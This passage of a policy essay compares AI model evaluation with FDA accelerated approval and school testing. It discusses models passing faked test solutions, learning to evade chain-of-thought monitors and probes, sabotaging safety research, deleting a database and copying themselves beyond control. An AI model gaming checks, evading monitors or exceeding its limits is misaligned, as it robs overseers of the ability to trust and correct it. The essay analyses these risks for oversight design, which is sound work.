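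When a programming task's checks accept a fake solution, a penalty for reasoning about the fake conflicts with the output reward, because the fake still earns full marks. Rewarding the model for writing its reasoning in readable English is probably close to orthogonal to that reward. If the developer repairs the checks so that a fake earns nothing, most of the conflict disappears and the model has much less reason to think about fakes. This is like lowering the return to coaching in the earlier example of a teacher dividing time between teaching and coaching. It suggests that developers should repair the output reward before they consider training on the chain of thought.

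The framework is useful because a developer can apply it in advance, but it may be hard to apply to a training run with thousands of tasks. A penalty that is orthogonal to the reward on most tasks could conflict with it on a few that contain unnoticed loopholes.

### Whether two detectors miss the same models

A developer who trains on some detectors and holds others back may still gain little, because a held-out detector is useful only if it catches the misaligned models that have learned to pass the ones used in training.

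Suppose again that 10 percent of models are aligned, and that every model passes detector A after being trained on it. The developer held back detector B, which 90 percent of aligned models pass. B used to catch 90 percent of misaligned models, but the remaining misaligned models all pass A, and B may be worse at catching them.

| Misaligned models that B still catches | Chance that a model passing B is aligned |
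|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 12.5% |

In the last row, B is nominally held out but provides almost no evidence. Results from before training might not reveal this, because A and B could miss quite different models at first, and training against A could then change the features that both depend on.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect something such as deception. Nanda thinks that if developers train a model against a fixed probe, they can probably build a new one afterwards that works. Nanda worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because the model may then lose whatever made it readable to probes in general. Retraining would probably also make the method more effective at changing behaviour, so developers may have to choose between a stronger training signal and a usable test. Nanda says nobody yet knows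 whether training against one probe would break other ways of reading a model's internals.

Researchers could test whether training on a detector is worthwhile by taking models with known, planted faults and several methods of detecting them, then training against one method. They would measure how much less often the fault occurs, and how much worse the other methods become at catching it when it still does. Suppose the fault falls from 40 to 10 percent of tasks and a second method still catches 75 percent of the remaining cases, down from 80. Training has then removed most of the fault and done little damage to the second method. If the fault falls only to 35 percent and the second method now catches 30 percent, training has barely reduced the fault and has made the second method much less useful.

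Repeating this with each method in turn would show which ones fail together. A developer could then train on one method and hold back another that had stayed accurate. The researchers would have to plant the fault so that they could tell when it occurs without relying on any of the detectors. The results might not fully carry over to faults that arise naturally.

Until such results exist, the best guide is how differently two methods work. Two sets of simulated scenarios are a poor pair even if different companies wrote them, because evaluation awareness could make both unreliable. In the comments on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, one reader suggests holding back the chain of thought, provided that developers never train on it or on anything similar. But according to the post, Anthropic has repeatedly trained on the chain of thought by accident, so anyone who relies on a held-out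 measure also needs records showing that it stayed out of training.

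## Confirming benefit after release and withdrawing what fails

Even a detector that isn't used in training will pass some faulty models. In MacDermott's example, half of the models that passed were misaligned. Drug regulators also approve some treatments that turn out not to help, so American law makes some approvals for serious diseases provisional. A company may sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, but it has to keep studying the drug, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if those studies don't show a benefit.

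### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created the accelerated approval procedure in 1992, when people with HIV were dying while companies ran trials long enough to measure survival. It covers serious and life-threatening conditions and has three steps.

To get accelerated approval for a drug, a company first shows that it improves a surrogate endpoint. *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 356* of the U.S. Code requires the FDA to judge that effect "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". Validated surrogates such as blood pressure meet a higher standard, so a company can use them to get regular approval with no further trial. After accelerated approval, the company has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug improves the outcome itself. The FDA then either converts the approval to a regular one or withdraws it. Each approval covers one use of a drug, so a company may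 lose its approval for breast cancer and still sell the drug for colon cancer.

The original rules already allowed the FDA to withdraw a drug if the company failed to pursue the confirmatory trial with due diligence (FDA Law Blog, *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence*, 2025). But many trials ran late. A 2022 federal investigation found that, of 104 drugs with incomplete trials, 35 had trials that had missed their original completion date (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026). The trial of pralatrexate, a lymphoma drug that the FDA approved in 2009, should finish in 2030. It is late mainly because it had not begun when the FDA approved the drug. Once doctors could prescribe pralatrexate, patients had little reason to join a trial that might assign them to something else.

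Congress strengthened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have the confirmatory trial underway before approval. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) is a draft and doesn't bind companies, but it shows how the agency interprets its new power. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the agency will look for a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and patients already enrolling. It also expects the label to describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit.

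*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished sooner if they began before approval. But companies with better drugs may start their trials earlier, so requiring an early start might save less time than this comparison suggests.

The rule is hardest for small companies to meet. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic heart and muscle disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. It planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive only on approval. The FDA still approved the drug in September 2025, based on a measure of muscle strength, and allowed the company to begin enrolling patients in the trial in early 2026.

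### How often the confirmation arrives

In an early estimate from 2015, Kim and Prasad examined 54 cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012, of which 36 were based on a surrogate. After a median of 4.4 years, randomised trials had shown longer survival for 5 of the 36 and no improvement for 18, while the effect on survival was still unknown for the other 13. The sample included both accelerated and regular approvals.

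*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looks only at accelerated approvals. It follows every one granted for a cancer drug from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years, and counts better quality of life as well as longer survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and estimates how many older Americans took each drug. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026), the third study in the table, covers approvals up to August 2025 that rested on trials with no comparison group.

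| Study | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still waiting | Benefit shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 20 (survival or quality of life) |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 | 51 | 16 | 23 | 27 (survival) |
| Du and colleagues | 161 | 71 | 23 | 67 | Not assessed |

In the first row, the FDA converted 29 approvals but only 20 drugs had shown a benefit, so at least 9 gained regular approval without showing that patients lived longer or better. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions of approvals granted between 2013 and 2023. Only 19 relied on survival, while 21 relied on a delay in the disease's progression and 7 on tumour shrinkage. One drug gained regular approval despite a negative trial.

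Most of these conversions therefore confirmed one surrogate with another, as an AI developer might check a model's good results in one set of simulated scenarios by running a second set. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, warns in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that once the FDA converts an approval, it loses significant leverage and has more difficulty getting further trials finished or removing the drug.

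A failure to show longer survival doesn't prove that a drug is useless. In many cancer trials, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. If the drug adds six months of life whenever patients take it, and nearly everyone eventually takes it, the two groups may live about equally long. This is a fair defence of some drugs, but it also means their trials could not have confirmed their benefit.

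Naci and colleagues found that breast cancer approvals without a survival benefit stayed provisional for an average of 36.4 months, compared with 16.3 months for those with one. This gave more patients time to take the drugs that didn't extend life, which a count of drugs would not show. Across all cancers, only 45 percent of the roughly 179,000 Medicare patients who got early access took a drug for a use that had shown a survival benefit. Good results end the provisional period quickly, but a company with a disappointing drug has a strong incentive to let it continue.

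Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 6 withdrawn cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since, most of them voluntary after a request from the FDA. Doctors also respond to bad results without waiting for a ban. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research on drugs that lost one approved use but stayed on sale for others. Doctors prescribed them less for the failed use after the negative trial, even though they were still allowed to. Publishing a clear result can therefore protect some patients before a regulator acts.

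All of this applies only to approvals the FDA labelled provisional. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most cancer drug approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates. The FDA therefore accepted those surrogates without requiring a confirmatory trial.

### Bevacizumab, Makena and aducanumab

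Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours. The FDA granted it accelerated approval for breast cancer on February 22, 2008, based on a trial in which it roughly doubled the median time before the disease progressed, from about 6 months to about 12, but patients did not live significantly longer. In later trials it delayed progression by much less, and survival still did not improve. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of a survival benefit partly to deaths that the treatment caused. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in December 2010, Genentech appealed, and the approval ended on November 18, 2011, according to the FDA's *Withdrawn*.

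The Institute for Progress points out that delayed progression is a good surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer but a poor one in breast cancer. The FDA had made a reasonable bet on a measure with a good record in a different disease, and the procedure corrected the mistake in under four years.

The FDA took much longer to withdraw Makena, a synthetic hormone for pregnant women who have already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, 36 percent of those who took it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. The FDA treated early birth as a surrogate for the baby's health and approved the drug in February 2011. Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women came out in 2019. Births before 35 weeks were about equally common on the drug (11.0 percent) and on placebo (11.5 percent), and serious illness or death among newborns was no less common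 with the drug.

Makena's defenders argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, many of them outside the United States, so it might have missed a benefit for the American women who needed the drug most. The first trial's placebo group had an unusually high rate of early birth, which is consistent with that argument but also makes the first result look less reliable. The FDA found no group of women in the second trial who clearly benefited. It proposed withdrawal in October 2020 and completed it in April 2023, twelve years after approval. Women had kept taking the drug for more than three years after the trial meant to determine whether it worked.

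Only three companies have contested a proposed withdrawal. The dispute over bevacizumab took 11 months, and the one over Makena took 30. The third, over the myeloma drug Pepaxto, took 7 months under the procedure Congress added in 2022. One case can't show that the new procedure is generally faster, but the result is encouraging.

With aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, the mistake was the initial approval. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two large trials that measured memory and daily function, but stopped both in 2019 because they seemed unlikely to succeed. A later analysis found a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. The FDA's advisers voted against approval. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval based on the reduction in amyloid instead, and three advisers resigned. According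 to FAS, the FDA's statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' outcomes in those trials.

Accelerated approval makes sense when nobody has yet been able to measure the outcome. Biogen had already measured it in two trials of aducanumab, with conflicting results, and the FDA relied on the surrogate, amyloid clearance, instead. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug worked. The surrogate may have some value. Of eight amyloid-clearing antibodies that reached late-stage trials, two others, lecanemab and donanemab, showed some slowing of decline. But two successes out of eight would have been a poor reason to disregard the trials of aducanumab itself.

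An approval based on weak evidence can also become a precedent. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, because it raised levels of dystrophin, the protein these patients lack. Key FDA staff had thought that a level of at least 10 percent of normal might predict a benefit, and the drug had produced less than 1 percent. The FDA later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. In November 2025 eteplirsen's manufacturer published confirmatory results for two of its drugs of this type. After 96 weeks, the difference in stair climbing between patients who took the drugs and patients on placebo was not statistically significant. The company still plans to apply for full approval.

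### What it costs to wait

The strongest evidence for early approval comes from AIDS, the disease that prompted it. In March 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval to indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, because it lowered the amount of HIV in the blood, a surrogate that regulators now treat as validated. A trial published the next year tested it in 1,156 patients who were taking two older drugs. Among those who added indinavir, 6 percent developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent of the others. Deaths from HIV in the United States fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. If the FDA had waited for the trial, many people who survived that year would have died before they could get the drug.

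For some cancer drugs, too, the benefit of early approval has justified the risk. Merck estimates that its immunotherapy pembrolizumab reached patients about three years sooner than it would have under regular approval. Naci and colleagues calculate that early access to all 90 cancer approvals gave Medicare patients about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022, or roughly five months per person. But three approvals accounted for 68 percent of that gain, while 41 gave none and 4 probably shortened lives. Medicare spent about $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value.

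Faster approval can also lead companies to develop more drugs. The Institute for Progress describes a 2015 study estimating that bringing a cancer drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. The life-year estimates leave out drugs that companies would never have developed under slower rules.

A simple formula shows what the overall balance depends on. Suppose a drug works with probability *p*. If it works, it gives each patient *b* extra years of life, and early approval lets *N* patients a year have it for the *T*₁ years before a confirmatory trial would have finished. If it fails, it costs each patient *h* years, through side effects or because they missed a better treatment, and it stays on sale for *T*₂ years. The expected gain from approving early is

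*N* × [*p* *b* *T*₁ − (1 − *p*) *h* *T*₂].

This example uses invented values of 10,000 patients a year, a 45 percent chance that the drug works, a gain of 0.5 years, a loss of 0.2 years, and a three-year trial.

| Time to withdraw a failed drug | Expected effect of early approval |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 3,450 years of life gained |
| 6.1 years | About zero |
| 9 years | 3,150 years of life lost |

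The same drug with the same early evidence is worth approving if the regulator can withdraw failed drugs in three years, but not if it takes nine. A regulator that withdraws failed drugs faster can therefore approve more drugs early. This is the best argument for the 2022 reform, and it should appeal to people who want faster access as much as to people who worry about bad drugs.

### Following pupils into adult life

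Education has no equivalent of a confirmatory trial. Officials who tie rewards to a test don't have to show later that the pupils' lives went better. Some economists have checked anyway by linking old school records to adult earnings.

In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming and colleagues studied Texas high schools in the 1990s, when the state used the same test whose gains looked inflated compared with NAEP results. Texas rated each school largely by the share of its pupils who passed. The state kept raising the required pass rate, so a school could be in danger of the lowest rating one year and fairly safe the next. This let them compare pupils who attended the same school under different amounts of pressure.

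When a school was at risk of the "Low-Performing" rating, its pupils scored higher on the state mathematics test. They were also more likely to finish a four-year college degree, and they earned more at age 25. Pressure on better schools to earn the higher "Recognized" rating had no overall benefit, and low-scoring pupils in those schools later completed less education and earned less. The schools had classified more of these pupils as needing special education, which removed their scores from the rating.

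These results are good evidence that gains on high-stakes tests can come with real benefits for pupils. Scores in Texas rose by more than pupils' knowledge did, but some of the pressure to raise them still improved pupils' lives. The long-run effect depended on how schools responded. A school in danger of the lowest rating apparently had to teach its weakest pupils more, while a school just short of a good rating could reach it by not counting them. An official who looked only at the published ratings would have seen success in both cases.

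In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff tested whether teachers who raise test scores also improve pupils' later lives. They linked the school records of about 2.5 million children in a large city to tax data. For each teacher they estimated value added, which is how far pupils' scores exceeded what their earlier scores and backgrounds predicted. Pupils taught for a single year by a teacher whose value added was one standard deviation higher were 0.8 percentage points more likely to be in college at age 20 and earned about 1.3 percent more at 28. Much of the effect on test scores had faded within a few years, so researchers who stopped following the pupils then would have wrongly concluded that good teachers have little lasting influence.

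This resembles the cross-trial method for validating surrogates, with teachers in place of treatments. Teachers who had a larger effect on pupils' scores also tended to have a larger effect on their earnings. The economist Jesse Rothstein disputes the size of the relationship. He argues that better teachers tend to get pupils who were already doing better, and that the long-run estimates change considerably with the choice of statistical controls. Chetty and colleagues also acknowledge that the city's schools did not use value added to reward or dismiss teachers during most of the period, so the results apply to conditions in which teachers had less reason to inflate scores.

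These studies came too late to change the policies they examined. Texas replaced its test in 2003, long before anyone knew how the pupils' earnings had turned out. Officials can still use the findings to design the next system, for example by not letting schools exclude weak pupils from a rating.

### What developers can do after a model's release

AI developers have several tools for finding and removing faults after release. One is replacing the model, which is much faster than anything in medicine. Most people use advanced models through the developer's own servers, so the developer can replace a model for all of them in hours. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, while the drug Makena stayed on sale for years after its trial failed.

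A developer can also release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published successively larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, over about nine months while it looked for misuse. Anthropic now restricts access by customer instead. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the version without the strongest safeguards. Releasing in stages limits how many people a fault can affect. It works as a test only if the developer decides beforehand what would stop the next stage, because a company about to earn money from a wider release can nearly always find a reason to continue.

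Monitoring a model after release has an advantage over any earlier evaluation because it covers the real tasks on which the developer wants the model to behave well. Developers run automated checks on conversations and investigate complaints, but this monitoring usually lacks the features that make a confirmatory trial informative: an outcome named in advance, a comparison group, a deadline, and a result that affects whether the product stays on sale. Without a comparison group, for example, a developer may not be able to tell whether 300 complaints a week is more than the previous model would have caused.

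The comparison group is also easy to lose. Researchers struggled to enrol patients in pralatrexate's trial once anyone could get the drug. Similarly, a developer who moves all users to a new model at once has nobody left on the old one to compare with. Keeping a small random share of users on the old version avoids this, as with the random audits of changes that a company ships because of an evaluation result.

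Incident reports can reveal striking and unusual harms, such as a coding agent deleting a company's database, but they are bad at revealing an increase in something that happens anyway. Only a comparison between groups would show that. Heart patients often die suddenly, so few doctors would have thought to report such a death as an effect of encainide. Similarly, a researcher who gets slightly worse advice from a model on safety experiments than on other work would probably blame the difficulty of the problem.

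California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses.

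### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

The United States has no comparable procedure, but its government has already forced a withdrawal. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

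The episode shows that a government can remove a leading model quickly, but not that it can do so for good reasons or return a model once the developer has met a known standard. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). An outsider therefore can't treat the return of the two models as evidence that they were safe, as a doctor can treat a converted approval as evidence that a drug helps patients if the confirmatory trial measured survival.

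The FDA had a similar experience when it did not follow its own withdrawal procedure, which calls for it to propose withdrawal, give its reasons and hear from the public. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and several patients died of liver failure after receiving it. In 2025 the FDA skipped those steps and demanded that the manufacturer stop all shipments. Parents protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment again for children who could still walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues see this as a reason to follow the formal steps, even though they are slower.

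Users can also resist when a developer withdraws a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Some had become attached to the model's warm manner. A developer who waits until millions of people depend on a faulty model may find it much harder to withdraw, particularly if users like the fault.

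### Who has to prove what

When evidence is missing or unclear, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A company that wants regular approval for a drug has to show that it works, so without evidence the drug stays off the market. Accelerated approval relaxes this requirement at the start but leaves the burden with the company. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the required trial fails to confirm the benefit or if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, without having to prove that the drug is harmful.

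A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would put the burden of proof on the government. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

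| | Who must show what before release | What justifies removal | Result if nobody produces evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular drug approval | The company shows benefit | Evidence that the drug is unsafe or ineffective | The drug stays off the market |
| Accelerated approval | The company shows an effect on a plausible surrogate | A failed or neglected confirmatory trial is enough | The FDA may withdraw the drug |
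| School accountability | Nobody has to show that higher scores will help pupils later | Officials or legislators change the policy | The policy continues |
| The leaked AI bill | The government must prove imminent catastrophic risk to block a model | The same proof | The model stays available |

Suppose evaluators find that a model sabotages safety research in 2 percent of simulated tasks, and they can't tell whether it would do so in real work. A drug company with an equally worrying result would have to resolve the doubt itself. Under the leaked bill, the government would have to resolve it, even though the developer has the model, the training records and most of the people who understand them. The government would also have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and a model that gradually corrupts research might not meet that condition until it was too late to prevent the harm.

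There are good reasons to make a government prove its case. Officials could use a vague power to punish a company they dislike or protect one they favour, and people are worse off each week they go without a useful model, as they are without a useful drug. Anthropic had just lost two models for 19 days under a power that did not require officials to convince a court first. But a law can limit officials without demanding proof of imminent catastrophe. Under the 2022 drug reform, the FDA must give notice and reasons, the company can appeal, and the public can comment, but the company still has to produce the evidence.

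The practical burden can also fall on the regulator even when the company is formally required to confirm a drug's benefit. Eteplirsen's manufacturer has been required to do this since 2016 and has not, but the drug stays on sale until the FDA acts. Officials who act against a popular product face angry patients and a company with good lawyers, while nobody blames them for one more year of delay. If approvals expired automatically, a drug would leave the market unless the regulator acted to keep it there. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the European Union's drug regulator comes closer to this, since companies there have to apply to renew a provisional approval.

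### Where withdrawal comes too late

A confirmatory study of a language model may end after the model has been replaced. About half of all accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021 converted to regular approval, after a median of 3.2 years. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 in November. At that pace, a study lasting 3.2 years would end about seven versions later. Its result could still show whether the original safety tests had predicted anything, as the Texas study did for a test that the state had already abandoned. But it would come too late to protect the model's users, and later models might differ too much for the result to apply to them. Developers can learn about common faults sooner, because these show up within weeks among millions of users.

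Withdrawal also requires control of the product. When a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, anyone can download a copy and run it privately. The developer can stop distributing the weights, and a government can forbid companies to offer the model, but neither can delete the copies. Elevidys is the closest medical case. Doctors give it once and nobody can remove it from a patient, so stopping shipments protected future patients but could not help the nearly 1,000 who had already received it. The problem is worse with open weights, because people can keep making new copies and can remove the safeguards. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs stronger evidence beforehand than one that keeps the model on its own servers.

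The most serious limit concerns harm that happens all at once. In the formula for early approval, the cost of a failure is *h* for each patient, multiplied by the time the drug stays on sale, so faster withdrawal reduces it. Suppose instead that a faulty model causes a single loss *H* soon after release, for example by helping someone start an epidemic or by copying itself beyond its developer's control. The expected cost is then

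(1 − *p*) × *H*,

and *T*₂ has disappeared from it. Withdrawing the model in a day instead of a year saves almost nothing. The only ways to reduce this cost are to raise *p* before release, by rejecting more faulty models, or to reduce *H* by limiting what the model can reach.
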